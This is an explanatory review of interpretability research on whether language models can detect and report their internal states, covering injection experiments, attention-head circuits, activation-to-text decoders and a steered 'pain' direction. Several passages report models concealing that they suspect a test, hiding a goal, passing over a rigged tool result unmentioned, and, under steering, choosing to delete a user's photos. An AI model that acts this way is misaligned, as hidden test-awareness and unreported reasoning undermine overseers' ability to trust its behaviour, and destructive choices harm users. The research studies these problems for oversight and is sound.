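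To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of its training. The copy from the first stage after pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, still raised many false alarms and couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), gives the model two answers to the same request and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The copy from this stage was the first to detect some injections with almost no false alarms.

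The researchers then repeated this step themselves, training the imitation-stage copy on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs in several ways:

| Training | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None (imitation-stage copy) | −11.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" reversed | −21.8 |

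So the contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter, not just exposure to good ones. Pairs about maths, code or science alone all produced some ability, so the subject hardly mattered. But when the researchers gave Gemma's base model similar training, the difference reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished version. Something else in Google's training must contribute, and the researchers don't know how preference training produces the gates.

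These results can be reconciled with Rubin and colleagues' finding that a base version of OLMo could usually identify which sentence contained an injection, because choosing a sentence doesn't require determining whether there was an injection at all. A base model may already carry a usable signal, and post-training may add a reliable default of "no" that an injection must overcome.

Post-training also suppresses correct reports. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised its detection rate almost sixfold, with a much smaller rise in false alarms. The share of injections it both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, at half the usual injection strength. Four other models also improved, while removing a random direction of the same size rarely helped. The gates kept working after this change, so they aren't just part of the refusal mechanism.

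Training the finished models to affirm that they have something like internal states also raised detection, with few extra false alarms. Training them to use emotional language raised false alarms as well. This is further evidence that a learned habit of denial hides some correct reports, and that training an expressive style doesn't work as well as removing that habit.

### Deciding whether to report, and what

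Zou and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this work: a transcoder only approximates the model, and another language model graded the answers. They instead patched the model's own attention heads during their test with ten labelled tokens, and read the model's choice of a label or "none" directly from its scores for the first word of the answer.

They found two small groups of heads. The 32 gate heads, about 3 to 4% of all the heads in each model, affect whether the model reports a change. In a later layer, one or two router heads affect which position it names. (The gate heads are different from Gemma's gates, which push towards "no" when nothing has happened.)

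| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection: answered "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Same, with gate heads reset | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Same, with gate heads reset but router outputs kept from an injected run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| No injection: named a position | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Same, with gate-head outputs from an injected run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

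To test the router heads, the researchers injected a concept at one token and made these heads attend to the word after a different token. The models then named that other token 63%, 70% and 36% of the time, more often than any other kind of answer. In another test, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's position 38 to 40% of the time and the gate's position less than 5% of the time.

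Zou and colleagues claim, based on the third row of the table, that the model doesn't translate the injection directly into an answer. In that row, the router heads supply the location, but the model still usually answers "none" if the gate heads carry no sign of a change, so something besides the location determines whether the model reports it. They regard this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, that a report should derive from a metacognitive representation.

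It is good evidence against the simplest route, in which the altered position leads straight to its label. But a fire alarm panel can also have separate circuits for sounding the siren and lighting up the right floor, so it may still register smoke on the third floor when the siren is disconnected. Neither circuit represents the panel's own state as such.

Zou and colleagues also argue that the models aren't just detecting anything unusual, because injecting random directions of the same size produced no more reports than injecting nothing. However, they selected the concepts for being easy to locate and didn't select the random directions that way. A detector of anything unusual could miss random directions if the model's later layers barely respond to them.

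Their comparison of easy and hard concepts supports this possibility. For concepts that the models located well, the changes in the gate heads' inputs were only slightly larger, but they matched what the heads respond to much more closely. In the first step of the heads' computation, the changes were 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, while the heads responded 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly to a change of a given size. So a model may fail to report a large internal change because the relevant heads barely respond to it.

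The two studies probably emphasise different components because their tasks differ. When researchers alter one token early in a prompt, only attention can carry the effect to the position where the answer begins. In Lindsey's set-up, the injection also acts at that position, so MLPs there can detect it directly. We can't assume one circuit handles every kind of report.

### What a model can put into words

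A model may also contain information that no report can reach. Gurnee and colleagues look for the information that Claude models can report, using a technique called the Jacobian lens. If an experimenter slightly changes an activation *h* at some layer, the final activations change too, both at that position and at later ones. The lens measures this effect and averages it over positions and a thousand texts:

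*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

Combining *J* with the step that turns final activations into word scores gives a direction for each word in the vocabulary. An activation with a large component along the "spider" direction tends to make the model say "spider", now or later, across many contexts. Without the averaging, the lens would also pick up whatever produced the word in a single text.

About 25 of these word directions are usually active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which, according to one theory, makes a small amount of information in the brain available to many processes, including speech. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts a mental image, which a person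 can describe, with the circuits that adjust the person's posture without their noticing.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. Swapping the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". This isn't very surprising, because the researchers had searched for directions that make the model say particular words.

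In a better test, they built concept directions without the lens, using Lindsey's method. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7% of its variance, and a part outside it. They then scaled both parts to the same size and used each to replace the model's chosen answer. The new word was among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part. The outside part's remaining effect disappeared when they kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

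They got a similar result with injected thoughts. When they injected "lightning" into the user's message, the model named lightning only when it reached the point of saying what the thought was about. However, the answer already began with a claim to have detected a thought, so this experiment tests whether the model can name an injected thought, not whether it can notice one.

Models also have some control over the J-space. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Telling a model to ignore a concept activated the concept less than telling the model to think about it, but more than not mentioning it. Just mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus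 on it, which weakens this evidence for control.

Much of what a model uses never enters the J-space, or enters it without affecting the task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose lines were about 46 characters long. It continued the passage with lines of about the same length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". They then swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. This changed the model's answer to "65" but didn't change where it broke its lines.

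The report therefore depended on one representation of the line length and the behaviour on another. Similarly, a model's self-report could closely track a state in its J-space and still be wrong about the information that controls its behaviour. We would need to check a report against the particular state we care about, not just any state that corresponds to the report.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the most active parts of the J-space while models described their own experience. The descriptions became mechanical and detached but stayed coherent. The same happened when the models described another person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space seems to supply vivid language about experience in general, so its effect on self-descriptions is little evidence that the models were observing experiences of their own.

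The lens has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token, so the model may still be able to report a concept in several words when the lens doesn't show it.

### Translating activations without asking the model

Another way to check a self-report is to have a separate system describe the same activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a system from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation *h* without the surrounding text and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. Training makes the error

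‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

as small as possible. A description that leaves out important information will usually lead to a poor estimate. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true, because the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this less likely by first training the copies on readable summaries. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

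The descriptions can help explain a false report. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that instead of the tool's answer. A separate circuit-tracing method supported this explanation.

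These descriptions can also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, and flagged a transcript if any of 50 descriptions showed such signs. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, and both of those transcripts were about designing tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it suspected a test. No one can check these suspicions directly. But when the researchers steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, the share of flagged transcripts moved in the expected direction in all six evaluations they tried, so the descriptions respond to a known internal change.

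The verbaliser's descriptions have two advantages over asking the model. The verbaliser receives only one activation, whereas a model answering a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed. A deceptive model also has a reason to lie about its suspicions, but training rewards the verbaliser for including whatever helps reconstruct the activation.

But the verbaliser's output also often includes invented people or sources that don't appear in the text. Its claims about broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur across several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured these errors only for claims about the text, which they could check. Nobody knows whether claims about the model's own thinking are equally reliable.

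The verbaliser can also miss a state. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model's answers mentioned suspicion of being tested more often than the verbaliser's descriptions did. This is partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from long answers, but even descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. In another experiment, descriptions from the middle of a model revealed a hidden goal that descriptions from a later layer didn't.

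If a model says it doesn't suspect a test and the verbaliser's descriptions contradict that, we have a reason to investigate, but we don't know which is wrong. Agreement isn't fully independent evidence, since the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model. If both describe a state as "distress", they may both have learned from human writing when to use that word. For now, the descriptions are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than as ground truth.

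### A threshold alarm has a circuit too

Macar and colleagues intervened on Gemma's gates much as someone might test the wire between a smoke alarm's sensor and its siren. Cutting the wire keeps the alarm silent during a fire, and sending a current through it sounds the siren without smoke. Experiments like these can show that a report depends on an internal change and that the influence stays inside the model, which covers Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality. They can't show that the model represents its own state, because a smoke alarm passes the same tests without representing its state.

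The details rule out the simplest alarm that Singh and colleagues proposed, which responds whenever an activation vector becomes too long. Longer concept vectors weren't easier for Gemma to detect, and random vectors of the same size didn't work in Zou and colleagues' test. But an alarm can combine many signals, so hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers that together suppress a few gates could still amount to an elaborate threshold. When Macar and colleagues moved gradually from a typical undetected vector to a typical detected one, detection stayed low and then rose steeply, as we would expect from a threshold.

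Singh and colleagues would find the evidence more convincing if the model also used the signal elsewhere. Macar and colleagues tested something close to this by training a single vector that they added to Gemma's activations on every trial. The vector raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. But the altered model became worse at recognising words that someone else had inserted into its response, catching 16.1% of them instead of 36.3%. It also reported less often that hints had changed its answers. These results show that a model can become much better at reporting injections while becoming worse at reporting other things about itself. But because the vector seems to have made the model more assertive, they don't prove that the original circuit is useless for other kinds of self-knowledge.

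The decoy prompts offer a more direct test. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues traced the gates, reported an injection far more often after Singh and colleagues' decoys than after real injections. Researchers could record the gates during both decoy and injection trials. If a prompt about sushi suppresses them in the same way as an injection of "sushi", the circuit responds to a preoccupation whatever its source. If the gates stay active and the model still reports an injection, a different mechanism produces its false reports, and the circuit may be more specific to injections than the model's answers suggest.

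## States that models carry but do not report, and training to report them

Tracing a circuit requires a report to trace, but an internal state can change what a model does without appearing in its reports. The clearest example is *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026), which injected a direction associated with pain into several open models and asked them what had changed. Their answers revealed almost nothing about the injected direction, although the same injection made some of them choose to delete a user's photographs.

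### The pain axis

The direction comes from Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe kinds of pain: injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The other five are controls, covering fear, other negative emotions such as anger, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They added "I feel:" to each sentence, recorded the activations at the colon and calculated

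*v* = average(pain) − average(controls)

They then removed from *v* the directions along which the control sentences vary most. In all 25 models they tested, a new pain sentence scored higher on the resulting direction than a new control sentence at least 91% of the time, where chance is 50%. Sentences about injuries that didn't hurt scored between the two, so the direction carries some information about injury as well as pain.

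Steering with this direction makes a model write about worthlessness, guilt and failure, and rarely about aches. It also changes the model's choices. Tagliabue and colleagues offered Qwen2.5 models two buttons, one of which would delete the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Steered models pressed the harmful button in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without steering, even when pressing it brought nothing in return. The largest model they steered answered factual questions as well as before, so the steering hadn't simply made it incoherent. They think the direction disrupts the model's avoidance of harm, and they found little sign that the model was trying to escape from pain.

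They also report that the direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. Ferrara's test gave less clear results. He quoted the same 20 insults and threats as if someone had aimed them at the assistant, a coworker or the user. The assistant version gave the clearly highest reading in only 3 of Llama 8B's 32 layers and 15 of Qwen 32B's 64. In late layers, harm to other people usually scored higher. "Pain" is therefore a convenient name for a direction that researchers found using sentences about pain, and the name is not evidence that the model feels pain.

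### Asking about the injected state

Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. He also tested both Qwen models with adapters, small sets of extra weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the models denying that they have feelings. He injected the pain direction at every token while the model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. Then, in a new turn, he asked what had changed and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. He tried three wordings and four strengths, one close to that used in the original experiments.

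He compared the reports with three controls. The first was sham trials, in which he injected nothing. In the second, he injected random directions, scaled to change the model's word probabilities as much as the pain direction did. Most earlier experiments had matched only the length of random directions, so models may have failed to respond to them only because the directions barely affected them. In the third, he gave the model the same conversation again, including the answer it had written under injection, but without any injection. This third control is an observer baseline in which the observer is the same model, so it is matched to the one that made the reports.

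Without the injection at the time of the report, the two smaller models and the 7B adapter version did not report pain in any trial for 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so from the text alone in 3 of the same 120. Qwen 32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. Without its adapter, it said in all 17,640 reports that nothing had changed.

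The injection had ended before these models answered, and reporting a past state might be harder than reporting one that is still present. Ferrara therefore kept the injection on throughout the question and the answer. At about the original strength, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports, but the same steered model also found pain in a neutral passage 38.3% of the time when asked to judge its tone, so the injection was affecting Llama's answers generally. Qwen 7B with its adapter named pain 2.2 percentage points more often about itself than about the passage. This was the only such excess for pain, and one or two small excesses would be unsurprising among so many comparisons.

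Three other results make the silence informative. The table gives them for the models without adapters.

| | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named pain at about the original strength, injection kept on | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe told pain from sadness just before the report | 100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Same kind of probe, given only the altered text | 58–62% | 72–74% | 62–66% |
| Named the state after training, on new tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
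| Deleted photos instead of switching on a lamp, no injection | not tested | 1.7% | 0% |
| Same choice, pain injected | not tested | 44.3% | 80.2% |

The state was still readable at the position where the model forms its answer, it affected choices, and a model could learn to name it. During training, Ferrara kept the text the same in every condition, so the model could answer correctly only by using its activations.

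The effect on choices depends on how the task is set up. Injecting sadness made Qwen 32B delete the photos in 29.2% of trials, far fewer than pain did, but when the other button did nothing, sadness and pain had almost the same effect. The order of the buttons also mattered. In another version of the task, which promised the model relief, pain made Qwen 32B delete the user's files in 67.3% of trials when that button came first in the description and 9.4% when it came second, so part of steering's effect is to make the model prefer the first option.

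### Could the question be at fault?

A trained habit of denial doesn't seem to explain why Qwen 7B doesn't report pain. The adapter changed the model's answers a great deal, including how readily it reported something, but didn't change its sensitivity to pain. Under one wording, the model reported a pattern with no emotional character in 90 to 96% of trials, whether or not Ferrara had injected anything.

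"Pain" may be the wrong word for this state, which might hide a few correct reports, but that can't explain why the models answered "nothing" so often. Llama's steered text contained words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but none for physical pain, and an unsteered model reading Qwen's steered answers often called them sad. A model that tracked this state perfectly might therefore describe it as worthlessness, and an experimenter who accepted only "pain" would repeat the mistake made with Paul in the two-choice heartbeat task. But at about the original strength, with the injection still on, Llama answered "nothing" in 93.6% of reports, Qwen 7B in 78.1% and Qwen 32B in all of them. Letting the smaller models describe themselves freely didn't help either.

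Some injected directions affected the models' reports more than others. With the injection kept on at the highest strength, Qwen 7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and only 7.5% of judgments of the neutral passage. Injecting joy, calm or the ocean also raised the probability of the matching label in Qwen, but usually by too little to change its answer. The pain direction had hardly any such effect, and nobody yet knows why the directions differ.

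### Who knows what in a masked test

Ferrara (2026) had developed the controls three months earlier in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. The model under test is not told whether its activations have been changed in a given run. The observer, a fresh copy of the model, receives only the visible text. Only the experimenter knows what changed, where and how strongly. In the main experiment, the question came before the model had written anything, so the observer had only the prompt.

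The design also includes two stronger observers, a more capable model and a classifier trained on the outputs, but Ferrara ran only the weakest of the three. This matters little for a negative result, since a model that can't beat a weak observer won't beat a strong one. A positive result would need to be checked against all three.

The test covered eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. The largest experiment compared 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs in two of them. The probability that a randomly chosen report from an altered run showed more sign of a change than one from an unaltered run was 0.5007, counting ties as half, while guessing would give 0.5. Ferrara calculated that the true advantage over guessing is very unlikely to exceed 0.15 percentage points. Whether the measured advantage is positive or negative depends on how unreadable answers are scored. Dropping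 them gives a d′ of 0.004, and counting them as "no change" gives −0.12.

But a probe at the altered layer detected the changes 95.8% of the time in Qwen 7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B, and probes in later layers made no errors on 48 test cases. A version of Qwen that Ferrara had trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 unaltered runs and all 100 runs altered with directions that were not in its training.

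The untrained Qwen's score could hide some sensitivity, because Qwen answered "no change" on essentially every trial. Ferrara found a hint of this in the confidence ratings Qwen gave with its answers, which were lower on altered runs. The ratings alone separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5. The very tight bound therefore applies only to these models' yes-or-no answers and doesn't limit what a more graded measure might find.

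### Reporting learned preferences

Training a model to report is one way to find out whether silence reflects a missing ability. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with the GPT-4o that had learned the random priorities of 100 imaginary characters, and with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both models had learned from 50 choices by each character, who always picked the option with the higher total

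ω₁*x*₁ + ω₂*x*₂ + … + ω₅*x*₅

where the *x* values are features such as ceiling height and the weights ω were random numbers from −100 to 100. Plunkett and colleagues asked about the weights in a fresh conversation, so that the models couldn't look back at their own choices. GPT-4o-mini's answers correlated at .50 with the weights behind its choices, close to GPT-4o's .54.

Plunkett and colleagues then showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. Since the weights were random, knowing one character's weights doesn't help predict another's, so the models must have learned something about how to report. The best comparable result for people that the researchers cite is a correlation of about .80.

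The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences no one had trained, raising the correlations from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. This kind of generalisation is more useful, because we mostly want to know about preferences that no one trained. But these preferences come partly from common sense. Most people want a larger flat, for example, and a model can choose and report accordingly without consulting anything about itself. Some of the gain could therefore come from practice at turning vague priorities into numbers. To find out how much, researchers could ask another model to guess the same weights before and after similar practice.

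Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models introspect. Training a model to make certain choices might also have given it a tendency to state the matching weights without inspecting anything. However, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful self-reports lag far behind good decisions during training and then emerge sharply, with some transfer between tasks. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report a much wider range of learned behaviours, and also leaves open whether they have privileged access.

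### Training models to notice injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injected concepts. Half of their detection examples contained a concept that the model had to name. The rest included random noise, prompts that suggested the wrong concept, and no injection at all. They injected only at the last token before the answer and tested the models on 121 new concepts.

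| Model | Detected before training | Detected after | Named the concept after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. When the researchers built the direction with a different method, Gemma usually still detected it if it was similar to the original direction. If it was very different, detection fell to between 1 and 9%, even though the direction had the same length. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to recognise a family of directions rather than to notice anomalies in general. Their training partly taught it to do this, since the correct answer for random noise was always no.

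The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. All five models that took a further test became easier to steer towards wrong answers, and the success rate of such steering rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma. So the models could report an injection but couldn't use that information more widely, as Singh and colleagues look for, such as to resist the steering.

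In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman looked for other uses of this training in Gemma 3 27B. They trained one copy only to say whether a concept had been injected and another to name the concept too. Both detected every injection of a new concept without false alarms. The copy trained to name concepts named 84.6% of them, compared with 2.6% for the other copy, which again suggests that detecting and naming are separate.

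Neither kind of training significantly changed how well the model could think about a concept on request while copying a sentence. Thompson and colleagues also asked whether an injected concept was living or nonliving, without naming it. The copy trained to name concepts answered "Popes" for popes and "living" for everything else, including concrete and spears. The test was small, with only six concepts, and the untrained model answered "living" for all of them. Still, a model that could identify concrete as the injected concept should have answered "nonliving".

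### Reports of ordinary internal states

Geiping studies internal states that occur in normal use, unlike injected concepts, but that researchers can still check. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) compares them to proprioception, the sense that tells people where their limbs are. In many recent models, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for every token. Geiping asks models questions such as which expert in layer 17 was ranked highest for the word "cat". In one of the models, a random guess would be right one time in 256. Imitating human descriptions of feelings wouldn't help a model answer either, because those descriptions don't mention expert numbers.

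He sorts earlier studies by four properties:

- Self-attributed: the model that has the state is the one that reports it.
- On-policy: the correct answers used in training describe the model as it is at that moment, and not an older copy.
- Internal: the report concerns a state that nobody can read directly from the model's output.
- Natural: the state is neutral and occurs in normal operation.

| | Self-attributed | On-policy | Internal | Natural |
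|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Plunkett and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Macar and colleagues | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Geiping | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Training changes the states that the model is learning to report, so the correct answers can change too. If the correct expert was number 12 earlier in training and is now number 40, the old answer teaches the model something false about itself, and the model can improve only by guessing from the words. Geiping therefore reads each answer from the same computation that he uses for training. He also gives less weight to questions that could be answered correctly from a simple table of words and their usual experts, which discourages the causal bypass found in other trained reports.

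His models learned to answer most of the questions, including which expert the router had chosen and which words the model had given high probability. They couldn't learn to report how much of the routing weight went to the leading expert. They kept most of their general abilities. They could also answer questions about earlier turns and about the routing behind a previous answer about routing.

Good answers could still come from a refined guess about which experts usually handle "cat". Geiping's definition requires the report to change when the state changes and the text doesn't. Rounding errors provide a natural test, because the router sometimes picks a different expert for the same text when two are nearly tied. The trained models named one of the two but could only guess which one the router had picked. This distinction is as fine as telling a heart rate of 70 from 70.1, so failing to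 make it is weak evidence against tracking. In a coarser test, Geiping forced the router to make different choices. The models' reports stayed well above chance accuracy, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one. The tests suggest that the reports partly track the router's choices but also rely on guesswork to an unknown extent.

### Does training reveal an ability or install one?

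Training Qwen to report its pain state might remove a restriction on an ability it already has, or it might build a new link from the state to the words. The state reaches the position where Qwen forms its answer, which is consistent with both explanations.

A model may learn to report a state quickly because it already had the ability or because the signal is easy to read. Thompson and colleagues' models learned detection in less than one pass through the examples, which the researchers take as a sign of a latent ability. A probe also learns quickly to tell pain from sadness, though it has no such ability before training. Reports that appear without training on the right answer are better evidence of a suppressed ability. Prompting and removing refusals have produced such reports for injected concepts, but removing Qwen's denials did not produce them for pain.

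Fonseca Rivera and Africa's analysis of Gemma suggests that training redirected a process the model already had. In the trained model, different injected concepts start out pointing in different directions, and the later layers gradually turn their effects towards one shared direction that leads the model to answer "yes". Before training, the layers transformed injections in a similarly regular way, but the result didn't point towards a report.

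Tests on untrained states can show how far the training generalizes. Ferrara trained models to name six directions (pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and one random direction), then injected five others. Qwen named the trained directions every time and the new ones at most 6% of the time. It called sadness "pain" in every trial and anger "fear" in 70%. Llama never named a new direction. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* reports a similar limit for individual neurons. Training carried over to new positions in the text, but not to new neurons or layers.

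This looks like a lookup table, though Ferrara points out another explanation. Training never rewarded "sadness" as an answer, so the models may have learned to avoid it. When he asked a question that wasn't used in training, Qwen named anger 51% of the time and sadness 17.5%. The number of examples probably matters too. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used 500 concepts, and their best models named over 70% of new ones. A model can memorise the answers for six states, but with 500 it may be easier to learn a rule.

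That rule could just be to say the word that the injection already favours, a direct translation that Lindsey doesn't count as introspection. Correctly naming a new state would be stronger evidence of introspection if the state didn't already make the model more likely to say that name. The pain direction is a good candidate for such a state.

Even wide generalisation wouldn't show whether the ability existed before training, because enough examples could teach the model a general link between states and their names. To find out, researchers could train some copies of a model with the correct names and others with scrambled ones, so that joy is called "bread" and the ocean is called "fear". If both groups learned equally fast, the training would be supplying the link. If the correct names were much easier to learn, even for states that don't make the model more likely to say their names,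 the model must already have connected them in some way.

Perez and Long hoped to train models to report states that researchers can check, then ask them about pain, which researchers can't check. Qwen's confident answers of "pain" when Ferrara injected sadness show how this could go wrong. Ferrara knew the answers were wrong because he had chosen the injection. If the state had arisen on its own, the same answers would have looked like real reports of pain.

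## Designing a test that guessing cannot pass

A researcher who injects a state into a model knows what a correct report would be. Researchers who study whether people can sense their own heartbeats can also check the reports, because a monitor records every beat. But in both kinds of experiment, a subject who guesses well can appear to sense an internal state without doing so.

Researchers who test language models mostly borrow from work on human metacognition, which is people's knowledge of their own thinking. None seems to have adapted a heartbeat task directly, although the parts of the two kinds of test match fairly well:

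| | Heartbeat test | Language model test |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A heartbeat, or a change in heart rate | A pattern of activations, natural or injected |
| Recording | Electrocardiogram or finger sensor | Probe reading, or the experimenter's record of the injection |
| Prior belief | "My heart beats about 70 times a minute" | What training taught the model to say about itself, or a default guess such as "apple" |
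| Instruction | "Report only the beats you feel" | A prompt that explains injections and invites or discourages a "yes" |
| Response | A count, or "in time" and "out of time" | A rating, a "yes" or "no", or a choice of label |
| Control task | Matching tones to a vibration on the hand | A similar question about something in the text |

Any part of a heartbeat test can go wrong, and so can the matching part of a test on an AI model. For example, the heartbeat signal is stronger in some people than in others. *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge* lists body fat and blood pressure among the factors that can affect how people perceive their heart rate. Similarly, the same injection may change one model much more than another, so a low score may just mean the signal was weak.

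A control task can help explain a low score. In the protocol for *A dense-sampling investigation of interoceptive variation across the menstrual cycle*, people judge whether tones match their heartbeats, then do a similar task with a flashing cross. Someone who fails both probably has trouble with the judgment itself. An experimenter could likewise ask a model which of four sentences is in French before asking which one had an injection. If the model can't answer the first question, its failure on the second is only weak evidence that it can't detect injections.

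### Where the comparison fails

Researchers can repeatedly add a direction to a model's activations, remove it and run the same text again. Heart rate is much harder to manipulate in people. Exercise raises it, but people know when they are exercising and can guess that their heart is beating faster. Khalsa and Lapidus (2016), in *Can Interoception Improve the Pragmatic Search for Biomarkers in Psychiatry?*, favour isoproterenol, a drug that acts on the heart much as adrenaline does. Experimenters can compare it with a saline infusion without telling anyone which is which, but they need a drip and a supervising doctor.

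The drug also affects the lungs and can cause dizziness or flushing, so a person might infer from these effects that their heart is racing without feeling it. Injecting a state into a model can fail as a test in the same way. *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* uses the term "causal bypassing" for any case where an intervention produces a correct report by a route that doesn't pass through the state itself.

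An electrocardiogram is also more reliable ground truth than a probe, which may respond to anything that distinguished the examples used to build it. Injection solves only part of this problem, because the experimenter knows exactly which numbers they added but not what those numbers do in later layers. Ferrara points out that a model sometimes compensates when researchers disable one of its components, so a large change at one layer may have little effect on the answer.

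Injecting sadness into a language model can directly make the word "sad" more likely, because the model computes its answer from the same activations that the researcher has altered. Ferrara calls this first-order leakage. Tests that ask people to count their heartbeats avoid this problem because a person's heart doesn't produce their speech. If it beats 41 times, they aren't more likely to say "41" unless they feel or estimate the beats.

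A model may also be able to guess the answer from the conversation. If it has just read a page of insults, it has plenty of evidence about what its state might be, whereas people in a quiet laboratory have no outside cue for when their next heartbeat will come.

### The shoulder-tap objection

One objection to injection experiments is that an injection comes from outside the model's normal processing. A model might detect it and still have no access to the states that arise in ordinary use.

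Results from people support this objection. Khalsa and Lapidus report that only about 35% of people can accurately perceive their heartbeats at rest, but all healthy people notice the change after a dose of at least 2 micrograms of isoproterenol. If we tested people only with that dose, we might conclude that everyone can feel their heartbeat, which is false for most people at rest.

Varying the size of the change can help. In *The Insular Cortex Dynamically Maps Changes in Cardiorespiratory Interoception*, Hassanpour, Simmons and colleagues (2017) gave 23 people saline and two doses of the drug in random order. The participants turned a dial to show how strongly they felt their heart and breathing. A minority reported stronger sensations after saline, most did after 1 microgram, and everyone did after 2. With more doses, we could estimate the smallest change people notice and compare it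 with how much their heart rates vary in everyday life.

A researcher could do the same with a model by recording a sadness probe's reading over thousands of ordinary conversations and calculating the standard deviation, which measures how much the reading usually varies. They could then express each injection's strength in standard deviations. If the model detects only injections of ten standard deviations, we learn little about its ordinary states. If it detects injections of one or two, the objection is much weaker, because ordinary conversations often produce changes of that size.

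Even a small injection may be unnatural, because it pushes the activations in a single direction, while a sad conversation changes many things at once. The researcher therefore also needs trials with natural states, even though the text may reveal what those states are.

### Setting up the trials

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can report a "sad" state, which here means only a high reading on a sadness probe. Each trial uses four neutral sentences, such as "The shop opens at nine." The researcher injects the sadness direction while the model reads one of them, then asks the model which sentence it was reading when its internal state was closest to sadness.

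The researcher runs each set of sentences four times, with the same wording but the injection in a different sentence each time, so the model can't get the answer from the text. This doesn't prevent causal bypassing, since the injection could still push the model towards the right answer directly.

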